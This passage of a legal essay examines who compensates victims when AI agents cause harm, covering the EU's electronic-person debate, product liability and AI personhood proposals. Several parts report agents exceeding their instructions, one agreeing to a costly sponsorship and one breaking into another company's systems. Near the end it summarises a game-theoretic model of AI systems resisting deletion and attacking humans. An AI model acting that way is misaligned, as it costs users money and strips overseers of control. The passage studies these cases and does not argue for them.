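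Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism". Lawmakers who only make sure that somebody pays, whether through no-fault compensation or legal personhood for AI, may neglect the habits that prevent accidents. A rich company might treat damages as a business expense. That is a good reason to have safety rules as well as liability, but unpaid victims are still a problem.

### Harm without carelessness

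The purchasing agent could leave two kinds of victim unpaid. One is a business that has a contract with the furniture maker, as the sawmill does. The other is a stranger who has no contract with it. For example, the agent might also direct the workshop's automated forklift to stack the first load of boards beside a public footpath, where the pile collapses and breaks a jogger's leg.

Unlike the sawmill, the jogger has no contract and would normally have to prove negligence. If the furniture maker and the developer both tested the system thoroughly and set sensible limits, the jogger may lose.

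How often victims go unpaid will depend partly on what counts as foreseeable. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that a developer cannot predict which mistake a model will make, and a user cannot predict which steps an agent will take. Some scholars reply that such failures are foreseeable as a class. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that deployers know or ought to know about this kind of harm because published incidents show agents exceeding their instructions. If courts agree, each well-known accident will make it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

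But as with the Law Commission's household robot, a company may know that one stack in a million will fall and still have taken every reasonable precaution. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such accidents to the collapse of a well-built bridge, for which nobody is to blame. They seem right about blame, but it is much less obvious that the jogger, who gained nothing from the forklift, should bear the cost.

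Strict liability would solve this problem. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by December 2026, imposes it on producers of defective software. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the directive covers defects that arise from what a system learns after deployment, which was Matthias's main worry. The jogger would still have to show that the software was defective, and one bad stack in a million might not be enough evidence.

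### Evidence on someone else's servers

Suppose instead that the agent's logs contain three warnings that the pile was unstable, and that the furniture maker ignored them. The jogger now has a good negligence claim but may never learn about the warnings. The logs are on the developer's servers, and neither company has reason to volunteer them. A court can order the companies to hand them over, but the jogger would then have to pay an expert to interpret them, which could cost more than the claim is worth.

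The court in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863) faced a simpler version of this problem when a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a man in the street. The court let him win without proving what had gone wrong inside, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. The jogger could make the same argument about the boards. But this inference usually requires that the defendant controlled whatever caused the accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that exclusive control is hard to assume when manufacturers, programmers and users all influence how a system behaves.

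A legislature could reverse the burden of proof, so that the furniture maker had to show it had been careful. A milder rule, like the one in the EU directive, would presume a defect if a company withheld evidence that a court had ordered it to produce. Either would give companies a reason to keep good records. Yao would also make record-keeping part of a developer's duty of care and use the log of exchanges between user and agent as the main evidence in court.

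These rules would help the jogger considerably, but the jogger would still need to show that the forklift's stacking caused the collapse, and not, for example, a lorry hitting the pile. Reversing the burden of proof is also no substitute for strict liability, because a company that had been careful could prove it and pay nothing.

### Several companies and one broken leg

The furniture maker may have bought its agent from a fine-tuner, a company that gave the developer's general model extra training for warehouse work. An employee may then have typed the instruction that led to the accident. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why responsibility is hard to allocate in such chains. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs but are often smaller and less technically capable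 than developers. Users know their own task best but may know nothing about the model's weaknesses.

This problem is older than AI. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium in 1987. Many people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each had contributed. Lauwaert and Oimann list a sleeping crew member, unchecked doors and flaws in the ship's design among the causes.

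Joint and several liability spares the victim most of that difficulty by letting them collect the full amount from any liable party. Suppose the jogger's damages are £100,000 and a court finds the developer 20% responsible, the fine-tuner 30% and the furniture maker 50%. If the furniture maker is bankrupt and each company owes only its own share, the jogger gets £50,000. Under joint and several liability, the jogger can collect the full £100,000 from the developer. The developer can then seek the other two companies' shares from them, but it bears the loss if they cannot pay. English law generally works this way when several parties cause the same injury, but many American states have restricted the rule.

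The rule applies only to parties who are liable. If the developer acted reasonably, the jogger cannot collect from it, however rich it is. Mukherjee and Chang describe a case in which everyone might escape liability. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates a team of agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can argue that the request was innocent, the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the agents.

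Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a graph of how each human, company and AI system contributed to the harm, which a court would use to divide responsibility among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. Yao focuses on the interaction between the user and the agent, and discusses a real case that resembles the sawmill's. According to a *New York Times* report from March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that much, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

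Yao asks whether the user had accepted such a large commitment as part of the plan, or whether the agent chose it without asking for approval. If the purchasing agent had proposed buying 90,000 boards and a manager had approved, most of the responsibility would presumably fall on the furniture maker. If the agent had never asked, the developer's design would look worse.

Both methods seem useful for dividing a bill between companies if the records are good, but they matter less to the victim. The sawmill can enforce its contract against the furniture maker whatever the log contains, and the jogger mainly needs at least one solvent company to be liable for the whole amount. Dividing responsibility very finely could even hurt the jogger where each company owes only its own share.

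### A customer who does not exist

Lauwaert and Oimann use the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is responsible but long gone. The sawmill would likewise have a valid contract claim but nobody to sue if the furniture maker turned out to be a fake business and the agent's real deployer had used a false name.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying each agent to an identifiable person or company in real time, partly so that victims know whom to sue. This would require a reliable way to tell which AI system had acted. The proposal would help most with honest businesses, which are usually not hard to find anyway. A fraudster could avoid being identified by using stolen details or running an unregistered agent.

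Stricter liability for the deployer would not help the sawmill, since it cannot find the deployer. The developer or the company hosting the agent may be easier to find, but the sawmill would need a legal ground for making either of them pay. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau may be a better model. Motor insurers fund it through a levy, and it compensates people injured by uninsured or untraceable drivers. A similar fund for AI agents could pay the jogger. It would probably be less generous to the sawmill, because a fund that covered every bad debt from an online order would be expensive and attract false claims.

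### A defendant with no money

Finally, a victim who finds the right defendant and proves the case may still not get paid if the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this as a serious problem for AI legal services, because many of the companies offering them are young and have little money. If one such company caused a thousand customers to miss a court deadline, it could probably compensate only a few.

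The economist Steven Shavell showed that companies with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, known as judgment-proof companies, have too little reason to be careful, as do owners with limited liability. Suppose a small company with £50,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 million of harm. The expected harm is £10,000 a year, but the company's own expected loss is only £500, because it cannot lose more than £50,000. A £2,000 safety check that halved the risk would prevent £5,000 of expected harm but save the company only £250, so the company would have no financial reason to buy it.

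Liability insurance can correct this if the premium reflects the risk. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, full cover would cost the company about £10,000 a year, or £5,000 with the safety check, so the check would be well worth buying. But the company would not choose to insure against losses that would mostly fall on others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that the insurance must be compulsory. It reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that judgment-proof companies behave as Shavell predicted, and some evidence that compulsory insurance helps. The increase in pollution after *Bestfoods* is also consistent with his prediction.

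Instead of requiring insurance, lawmakers could require anyone who runs an AI agent to hold a minimum amount of assets. That would also protect victims, though it would exclude small businesses that could afford a premium but not a large reserve. Under either rule, a victim could still go partly unpaid if the harm exceeded the required coverage or assets. Insurers may also struggle to price the risk of a new kind of agent, so early policies might have low limits or broad exclusions.

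### How much strict liability would fix

Many lawyers think existing legal tools can deal with most of these problems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* describes strict liability as a way courts and legislatures have already coped with complicated technology that makes cause or foreseeability hard to prove. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends general rules more broadly. Inventions from the printing press to the elevator have alarmed people and prompted laws that later got in the way. Dickinson would let judges apply ordinary tort and contract law case by case, because lawmakers cannot predict how a technology will develop and large companies tend to shape rules written for their industry.

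The sceptics are largely right about harm that occurs without anyone being careless. If the furniture maker were strictly liable for its forklift, the jogger would not need the logs either, and would have a clear defendant however many companies helped build the system. Dickinson's worry about industry influence also applies to AI personhood, since developers would have a strong interest in how a legislature wrote the personhood statute.

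Strict liability does not help victims collect from a deployer who cannot be found or has no money. It might even lead more companies to put risky agents into small subsidiaries, since they would have more liability to avoid. Judges can award damages against a company, but they are poorly placed to set up a compensation fund or require a whole industry to buy insurance. Those measures usually need legislation, but it does not have to make AI systems legal persons.

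### What a new legal person would have to add

If a legislature made the purchasing agent a legal person that could owe duties and be sued, this could help the jogger even where no human was careless and the agent owned nothing. If the agent had stacked the boards higher than a competent human driver would have, a court could hold the furniture maker vicariously liable, provided the statute allowed it. A simpler statute could make businesses liable for their AI agents as they are for employees, without making the agents legal persons.

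Legal personhood for AI agents would do little for a victim who lacks evidence. The victim could sue the agent without showing which human had made a mistake, but the records would still belong to the companies. When several companies are involved, the agent would be a single obvious defendant, but suing it would help only if it had enough money to pay or if the companies remained liable alongside it.

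The case for personhood is strongest when nobody can find the agent's deployer. A victim could sue the agent itself and collect without knowing who deployed it, much as a claimant can have a ship arrested and recover from its sale without knowing who owns it. This would work only if the agent had its own bank account or insurance policy.

When the deployer is too poor to pay, creating a new legal person helps the victim only if it brings in new money or protects money that other creditors would have taken. Suppose the furniture maker has £100,000 and moves £40,000 into an account belonging to the agent. If both remain liable, the jogger can still claim against the full £100,000. The jogger may also be better off if the furniture maker goes bankrupt, because its bank could not take the agent's £40,000. If the statute releases the furniture maker from liability, the jogger can claim against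 only £40,000. An insurance policy in the furniture maker's name could pay the full claim without the need for a new legal person.

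## The European Union's debate on electronic persons

In 2017 the European Parliament included both insurance and a new kind of legal person, the "electronic person", in one paragraph of a resolution on robots. The electronic person attracted most of the criticism. By 2020 Parliament had abandoned the idea, and in 2024 the EU instead widened the liability of companies that make software.

### What Parliament asked for

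Normally, only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can propose EU laws, but the European Parliament can ask it for a proposal. Parliament did so on 16 February 2017 in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The Commission could refuse if it gave reasons, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017).

The majority was large, but official sources disagree about the count. A European Parliament press release gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, while a summary in the Parliament's legislative database gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The first count is probably right, because Agence Europe also reported it after the vote, in *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*.

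Parliament's reasoning resembled Matthias's argument about machines that learn. A 2016 draft, quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2016), declared the ordinary liability rules insufficient and called for rules on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts. In the final text, Parliament only questions whether the ordinary rules are enough, but it also claims that they will fail when a robot makes its own decisions, because they would not identify who should pay. This claim is hard to reconcile with another passage, where Parliament accepts that manufacturers, owners and users could be strictly liable for a robot. If the owner is strictly liable, the victim knows whom to sue, whatever the robot decided.

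In paragraph 56, Parliament kept responsibility with humans "at least at the present stage". It added that the longer a robot had been trained, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. For today's AI agents, this would probably place much of the responsibility on the developer.

Paragraph 59 asked the Commission to study several options for the future:

- *Compulsory insurance.* Producers or owners of certain robots would have to buy cover, as car owners do.
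- *A compensation fund.* Among other things, it would pay for damage that no insurance covered.
- *Limited liability.* Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users could limit what they owed by paying into a fund or buying insurance jointly.
- *A public register.* Anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for property damage.
- *Electronic persons.* In the long run, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

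The last option, point (f), is a single sentence. It leaves out where an electronic person's money would come from and whether the owner and manufacturer would remain liable.

The limited liability option in point (c) received less attention but posed a more direct risk to victims. It could have shielded manufacturers from liability without making their machines legal persons. Suppose a forklift's manufacturer paid into a fund, and the law capped its liability at €50,000 in return. If the forklift caused a jogger €100,000 of injuries, the jogger would bear half the loss unless the fund or someone else paid the rest. Parliament said elsewhere that, except for property damage, the law should not restrict compensation solely because a "non-human agent" caused the harm, but that might not rule out a cap offered in exchange for contributions.

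Parliament's definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support". The forklift would have qualified, but the purchasing agent that ordered 90,000 boards probably would not, because it is only software. This was odd, since Parliament had also worried about machines that choose their trading partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts.

An annex set out what the new law should contain. The annex's recommendations on liability included compulsory insurance and a fund to supplement it, but not the creation of electronic persons.

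### An open letter from the experts

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, organised the opposition. The Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI, and Nevejans warned in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018) that the strategy might include legal personality for robots. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reported that April that 156 experts from 14 countries had signed the letter, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. By 8 June, 257 had signed, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), in which one signatory explains the decision to sign.

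Cuddy (2018) reported in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* that the signatories supported EU rules on robotics but called the electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They first disputed the premise that liability for a self-learning robot's actions would be impossible to prove. They argued that Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots, partly because of science fiction and sensational announcements.

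The legal part of this criticism has held up better than the technical part. AI agents now do much of what Parliament described, including negotiating and buying, but courts have still found ways to attribute a machine's output to a company, as in the Air Canada case.

The letter then rejects three models for a robot's legal status. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces them in a rough translation.

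The first model bases a robot's legal status on that of a human being. The signatories argued that a robot with this status would have human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of humans. This is a good reason not to give robots all human rights and duties, but Parliament had not suggested doing so. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was also circular, because it assumed that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights.

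The second model for robot personhood is the company. The signatories objected that humans represent and direct a company but not a robot. This seems wrong for most robots, which have owners and manufacturers. If a robot has no representative, a statute could appoint one, as New Zealand's did for the Whanganui River. It would be harder to decide whether a robot's representatives should also pay for the harm it causes.

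The third model is a trust, in which a trustee manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories considered trusts too complicated and noted that a robot's trust would still need a human trustee. A court could at least address its orders to the trustee, but the trustee might not have enough money to pay a victim.

The objection that matters most for liability is that manufacturers would escape it. This objection is not in the published letter, but Nevejans made it separately, telling Delcker that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers". Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who also signed the letter, called Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to avoid responsibility. Delcker reported that some manufacturers supported the change, but point (f) would not have released them from liability by itself, because the Commission would still have had to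 propose a law that did so.

Other critics raised more practical problems. At a Utrecht seminar described on RENFORCE Blog, the EU law scholar Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of legal person. The EU can harmonise national laws when its internal market requires it, but a new civil law regime for robots would be hard to justify on that basis. According to the blog, it is also doubtful that anyone could define an autonomous robot precisely, because even a simple computer simulation "takes decisions" by following rules.

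Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that electronic personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. She compared robots to cats, which make their own decisions without being legally responsible for them. The comparison is useful because a law can make an owner pay for an animal's unpredictable behaviour without treating the animal as a legal person.

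A deeper objection, made by Bryson (2026) in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, is that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, so making any artefact a legal person would damage justice and democracy. But companies are not humans' peers either, and the law has given them limited personhood for centuries. The objection is more convincing against giving AI systems votes than against giving them bank accounts from which they must compensate the people they harm.

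### Delvaux's defence

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg socialist who had drafted Parliament's report, replied on 13 April 2018. Hansens reported in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that Delvaux said Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the consequences of a new legal status. She preferred a risk-based approach, which would hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. She also complained that the experts had read only part of the report.

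Delvaux described Parliament's request correctly. In paragraph 59, Parliament asks the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" a list of options, and the liability rules recommended in the annex do not include electronic persons. The experts still had reason to intervene, because Parliament's argument that ordinary rules would fail made a new kind of person look more necessary than it was.

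Supporters of electronic personhood intended victims to be compensated. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, wanted robots to have a legal personality "like companies have", and advocates suggested that a robot's earnings could pay for compulsory insurance. This could work for a profitable factory robot, but someone else would have to pay the premium for a care robot that earned nothing.

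Delvaux herself was not committed to the idea. She told Delcker that Parliament might eventually decide it was a bad one, and that her main aim had been to start a public debate.

### A warning about incentives

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, had opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI almost a year before the open letter. Its opinion on AI, whose Polish version is *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), passed on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

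In a later English summary, the EESC (2019) warned that legal personality would "hollow out" the preventive effect of liability law, create moral hazard and invite abuse. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. If an electronic person, rather than the manufacturer, had to pay for a forklift's accidents, the manufacturer would save little by making the forklift safer. The committee offered no data, but the increase in pollution after *Bestfoods* suggests the concern is realistic, though it applies only if the new status reduces what the humans owe.

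Catelijne Muller, who drafted the committee's opinion, also dismissed criminal liability for machines, according to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*. Muller thought there would "always be a natural person to pursue". But that person may be hard to find if the agent's deployer has used a false name.

Two other bodies with very different concerns reached similar conclusions in response to EU consultations. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, rejected legal personality for robots for at least the next 10 to 15 years. It thought the principles of European transport and insurance law were enough to build on. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, also warned against paragraph 59(f).

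The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, without proposing electronic persons.

### The expert group's driverless car

The Commission had also asked a group of experts whether liability law needed to change. Their report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes. The experts thought that the risks behind harm caused by these systems could generally be traced to existing people or companies. Where that was not possible, they preferred new duties for people and companies to a new category of legal person.

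The experts left open the possibility of electronic persons in some circumstances. They said that any new legal personality should come with assets, so that victims could collect compensation. An electronic person would also need the legal capacity to acquire property, which would raise questions about how it could make transactions.

The experts illustrated the difficulty with a fully autonomous car that was liable in place of its operator. Victims would receive money only if someone insured the car or gave it assets. If existing insurance would pay €5 million after a crash but the car had only €1 million, victims would be worse off and would try to sue whoever benefited from its operation, which the experts called "piercing the electronic veil". If the car had access to the full €5 million, victims would be no better off than under the existing rules, and the car's legal personality would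 be a formality.

This is the best argument in the European debate because it is based on what victims would actually receive if AI systems had legal personhood. But it holds only if existing law can identify someone to insure the car or pay the claim, which may not be possible if the operator has disappeared.

The experts recommended changing the duties of people and companies rather than creating a new legal person. They proposed strict liability for operators of technology that could cause significant harm in public places. If one operator decides to use a system and a "backend" operator continuously supports it and shapes its features, whichever has more control over the risk would be liable. For many AI agents, the backend operator would be the developer. The experts also thought that a business using a machine in place of a human helper should be liable for it much as it would be for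 the helper. They supported compulsory insurance for some technologies, and compensation funds for people harmed by unidentified or uninsured ones.

The report dealt only with liability and took no position on whether AI systems might one day have a role in running companies.

### Parliament changes its mind

On 20 October 2020 Parliament adopted another resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The German conservative Axel Voss had drafted it. This time Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they caused nearly always resulted from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. A separate resolution on intellectual property, adopted the same day, also rejected legal personality for AI.

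Parliament attached a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would have had to show that they were not at fault. Neither group could have avoided liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously, a defence close to the one California later banned.

The draft also capped strict liability for each accident at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. If a high-risk system injured five people who each lost €1 million, they would share €2 million under the cap, or €400,000 each. They could still bring product liability claims against the manufacturer. Parliament had dropped electronic persons but kept its 2017 idea of limiting what operators owed. In return, victims would no longer have had to prove carelessness, and compulsory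 insurance would have made payment up to the cap more certain.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The Commission did not adopt Parliament's draft. In September 2022 it proposed a more modest AI Liability Directive, alongside a revision of the EU's product liability rules. The AI Liability Directive would have left each country's negligence law in place and made it easier for victims to prove their case.

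In the earlier example, the forklift's logs contained three warnings about an unstable pile of boards. If the forklift's AI system counted as high-risk, a court could have ordered the companies to disclose those logs once the jogger had shown the claim was plausible. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they had breached the duty of care the logs were meant to prove or disprove.

The proposal would also have made it easier to prove that carelessness had affected an AI system's behaviour. If the jogger proved that the furniture maker had ignored the warnings, the court could have presumed that this failure affected how the forklift stacked the boards, provided such a connection was reasonably likely. The jogger would still have had to show that the stacking caused the injury, and the furniture maker could have tried to disprove the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk,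 the presumption would have applied only where the connection was excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal did not introduce strict liability or compulsory insurance. It would have had the Commission review the need for these measures five years after the rules took effect. A jogger hurt by a business's forklift would therefore have gained very little if the business had been careful.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Voss, who was steering the bill through Parliament, opposed the withdrawal. That July a study by Andrea Bertolini for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, which would have gone further than the abandoned proposal.

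Withdrawing the bill left negligence claims to national law, where rules on evidence differ by country. It also removed help for victims whose losses fall outside product liability, such as job applicants who faced unlawful discrimination by an AI system.

### Software becomes a product

The EU did adopt its revision of the product liability rules. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, so for some time two people harmed by similar software could have different rights depending on when its maker released it.

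Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

Liability remains strict, but a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers defects that arise from what a system learns after release, from updates under the manufacturer's control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.

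The jogger could sue the forklift's manufacturer. The developer could also be liable if its model was a defective component that the manufacturer had built into the forklift or allowed someone else to add. If the manufacturer were outside the EU, the jogger could sue its importer or authorised representative, and in some cases the warehouse company that shipped the forklift. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. The directive also removes the 1985 law's option for countries to cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items.

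The rules on evidence resemble those in the withdrawn proposal but apply to all products. Once the jogger presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
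- The product obviously malfunctions during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the jogger only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. In every case, the defendant can try to prove otherwise.

These presumptions should help considerably with opaque AI systems, but the manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might use this defence for a new kind of failure. It would be much less convincing for an agent that exceeded its instructions, which is a well-known risk. Member states can remove the defence in some circumstances, so the outcome may vary between countries.

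Each member state has until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In September 2025, Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to replace the country's Product Liability Act. If a country missed the deadline, victims there generally could not enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges would have to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

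### Losses outside the new rules

The directive would not help the sawmill, because only human beings can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. A business's financial loss from an unwanted order does not qualify, so the sawmill would still depend on its contract with the furniture maker. Someone who lost savings because an AI agent made a bad investment would also need another legal basis for a claim.

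The directive covers property and data only in part. If the falling boards crushed the jogger's bicycle, the jogger could claim for it. A courier who used a bicycle exclusively for work could claim under the directive for an injury but not for the bicycle.

Many deployers also fall outside the directive, because it mainly covers those who make, substantially modify or supply products. If the forklift worked as designed and the furniture maker had told it to use the footpath, the jogger would probably have to sue for negligence under national law. The withdrawn directive would have made negligence easier to prove. If both the forklift and the instructions were reasonably safe but the pile fell anyway, the jogger might have no claim against anyone.

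The directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance. If every liable company is bankrupt, a member state may pay victims through a compensation scheme but does not have to create one. Parliament's 2017 annex recommended both compulsory insurance and a fund, and the EU has adopted neither as a general requirement for AI.

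## Proposals to give AI systems a legal status of their own

The European Parliament never explained where an electronic person would get the money to pay for the damage it caused. Other designs for AI personhood are more detailed, and they differ in which rights the AI system would receive, what the law would require in return, and whether the humans behind the system would still have to pay.

### An AI that manages a trust

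The oldest detailed design, in Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), has an AI system managing property as a trustee. Solum imagined software taking over the role gradually. At first it advises a human trustee and handles routine payments. Later it invests better than humans do, so people who set up trusts instruct the trustee to follow its advice, and one human nominally looks after thousands of trusts. Finally, someone sets up a trust with no human trustee, perhaps to save the fee or because human trustees sometimes steal.

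A trustee who invests carelessly must repay the loss, which an AI system with no property could not do. Solum suggested that the AI could buy insurance. If it could do so at a reasonable price, the insurer would compensate the people who had lost money, and the AI would need no other assets. Solum thought an AI might even cost less to insure than a human. The law could also hold the manufacturer liable for a malfunction, and nothing in Solum's scenario removes that liability.

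Insurance works well for carelessness but less well for deliberate wrongdoing, which policies may exclude. Solum thought this hardly mattered for software built to run trusts, because it would be incapable of stealing. But he conceded in a footnote that a more intelligent system might break the law on its own initiative, for example by trading on inside information it had obtained from other AI systems. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems was more like this system than the trust software. Personhood could even make such harm harder to insure. If the agent is legally a tool, its deployer can tell the insurer that nobody intended the break-in, but if the agent is the insured person, the insurer might argue that the agent intended it.

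Solum also doubted that software could cope with surprises. If a trust required its trustee to buy Imperial Russian bonds and a revolution then made them worthless, a simple program might keep buying them because the price was low. It might also be unable to judge when to settle a lawsuit. Solum therefore considered a limited kind of trusteeship, in which the AI would run simple trusts and a human would take over if something unexpected happened. Solum wrote that the law should not allow even this if a lawsuit would leave the trust with nobody to defend it.

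Solum answered the objection that the human on call would be the real trustee by saying that this would be a strange description of someone who had never had anything to do with the trust. That seems right, but who counts as the trustee matters little to a beneficiary who has lost money. The beneficiary needs an insurance policy that is still in force and someone who will respond to the claim.

### Granting only part of the status

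German law recognizes partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*), which lets an entity hold some rights without being a full legal person. An unborn child can inherit property, for example, provided it is later born alive. Some German scholars would extend the idea to software. The legal theorist Gunther Teubner has proposed letting software agents make contracts as representatives of the businesses that use them, and holding those businesses liable for the agents' wrongful decisions.

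Under this design, the furniture maker's purchasing agent would own nothing, and the furniture maker would still have to pay. As with full personhood, the jogger might gain, but the sawmill might lose if the furniture maker could show that its agent had exceeded its authority.

A related proposal would give AI agents duties without rights. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work by O'Keefe and colleagues on "law-following AI". Developers would design agents to refuse illegal instructions, even from the people the agents work for, and the law would treat the agents as "legal actors" but not as legal persons. This might prevent some harm, but it would not give the agents any money, so victims would still have to collect from humans or companies.

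Many scholars have suggested a sliding scale on which an AI system gains more rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous. Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that more autonomous systems should instead receive fewer rights and duties of their own, according to a book chapter quoted in *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, an online essay that misspells her name. Her reason is that the usual scale would give the most autonomous systems the fullest personhood, and so give their developers the most protection from liability.

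The essay illustrates this with an attack on an electricity grid. On the usual scale, a developer could be liable if its model told a user how to cause a blackout but protected if a more autonomous model caused one by itself. Developers would then have a reason to release only models autonomous enough to shield them from liability. On Banteka's scale, the developer would be liable for the autonomous model and so have a strong reason to test it before release.

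Banteka is right about the incentives, as the effects of *Bestfoods* suggest. The inverted scale is less convincing at its other end, where the simplest systems would get the broadest personhood. An airline might then escape liability for a basic chatbot but not for a sophisticated one. It would be safer to deny developers the protection in both cases. Companies might also try to make their systems look less autonomous, for instance by paying someone to approve every action without reading it. As the essay points out, keeping developers liable does not help if they are bankrupt, dead or unknown.

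### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose much broader rights. They mainly want to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humans and future AI systems at least as capable as people. They would let these systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrongfully damage them.

Their argument starts with an AI system whose goals differ from its owner's. If the goals overlap by 40%, the company would prefer to replace the system with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system cannot achieve its goals if the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disable the other permanently, or leaves the other alone. The numbers are illustrative and show how much each side would gain:

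| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Threatening the AI system with punishment would not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Kurki thinks that the threat of disabling a system could deter it. Both claims can be true, because the threat works only if the system expects to keep running as long as it obeys the law.

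Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution, because every gain for the AI would be a loss for humans. In one version of their game, humans stop deleting AI systems but still make them work mostly for human ends. Humans get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, so neither side wants to change course. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides. The AI must get more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to an attack, which leaves humans with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. AI systems might also expect humans to withdraw the right once it became expensive.

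Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power that it could use as it liked. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Contract rights make the deals enforceable, and property rights stop the owner from confiscating what the AI earns.

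Once an AI system has property and income, courts can take them away. They could fine it or bar it from certain kinds of business, with penalties in proportion to the offence. Lawmakers could require it to keep records of its use of computing power, and forbid it to buy weapons or improve its own abilities without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to privacy or a right to copy themselves, because either could make them more dangerous.

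The model depends heavily on patience. It treats a deal in the distant future as being worth as much as a deal today. Salib and Goldstein write that if the players valued future deals less, they would in general just need more of them. That is true only if the difference is very small. Let *d* be the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. An endless series of deals worth 3 each is then worth

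*3 / (1 − d)*

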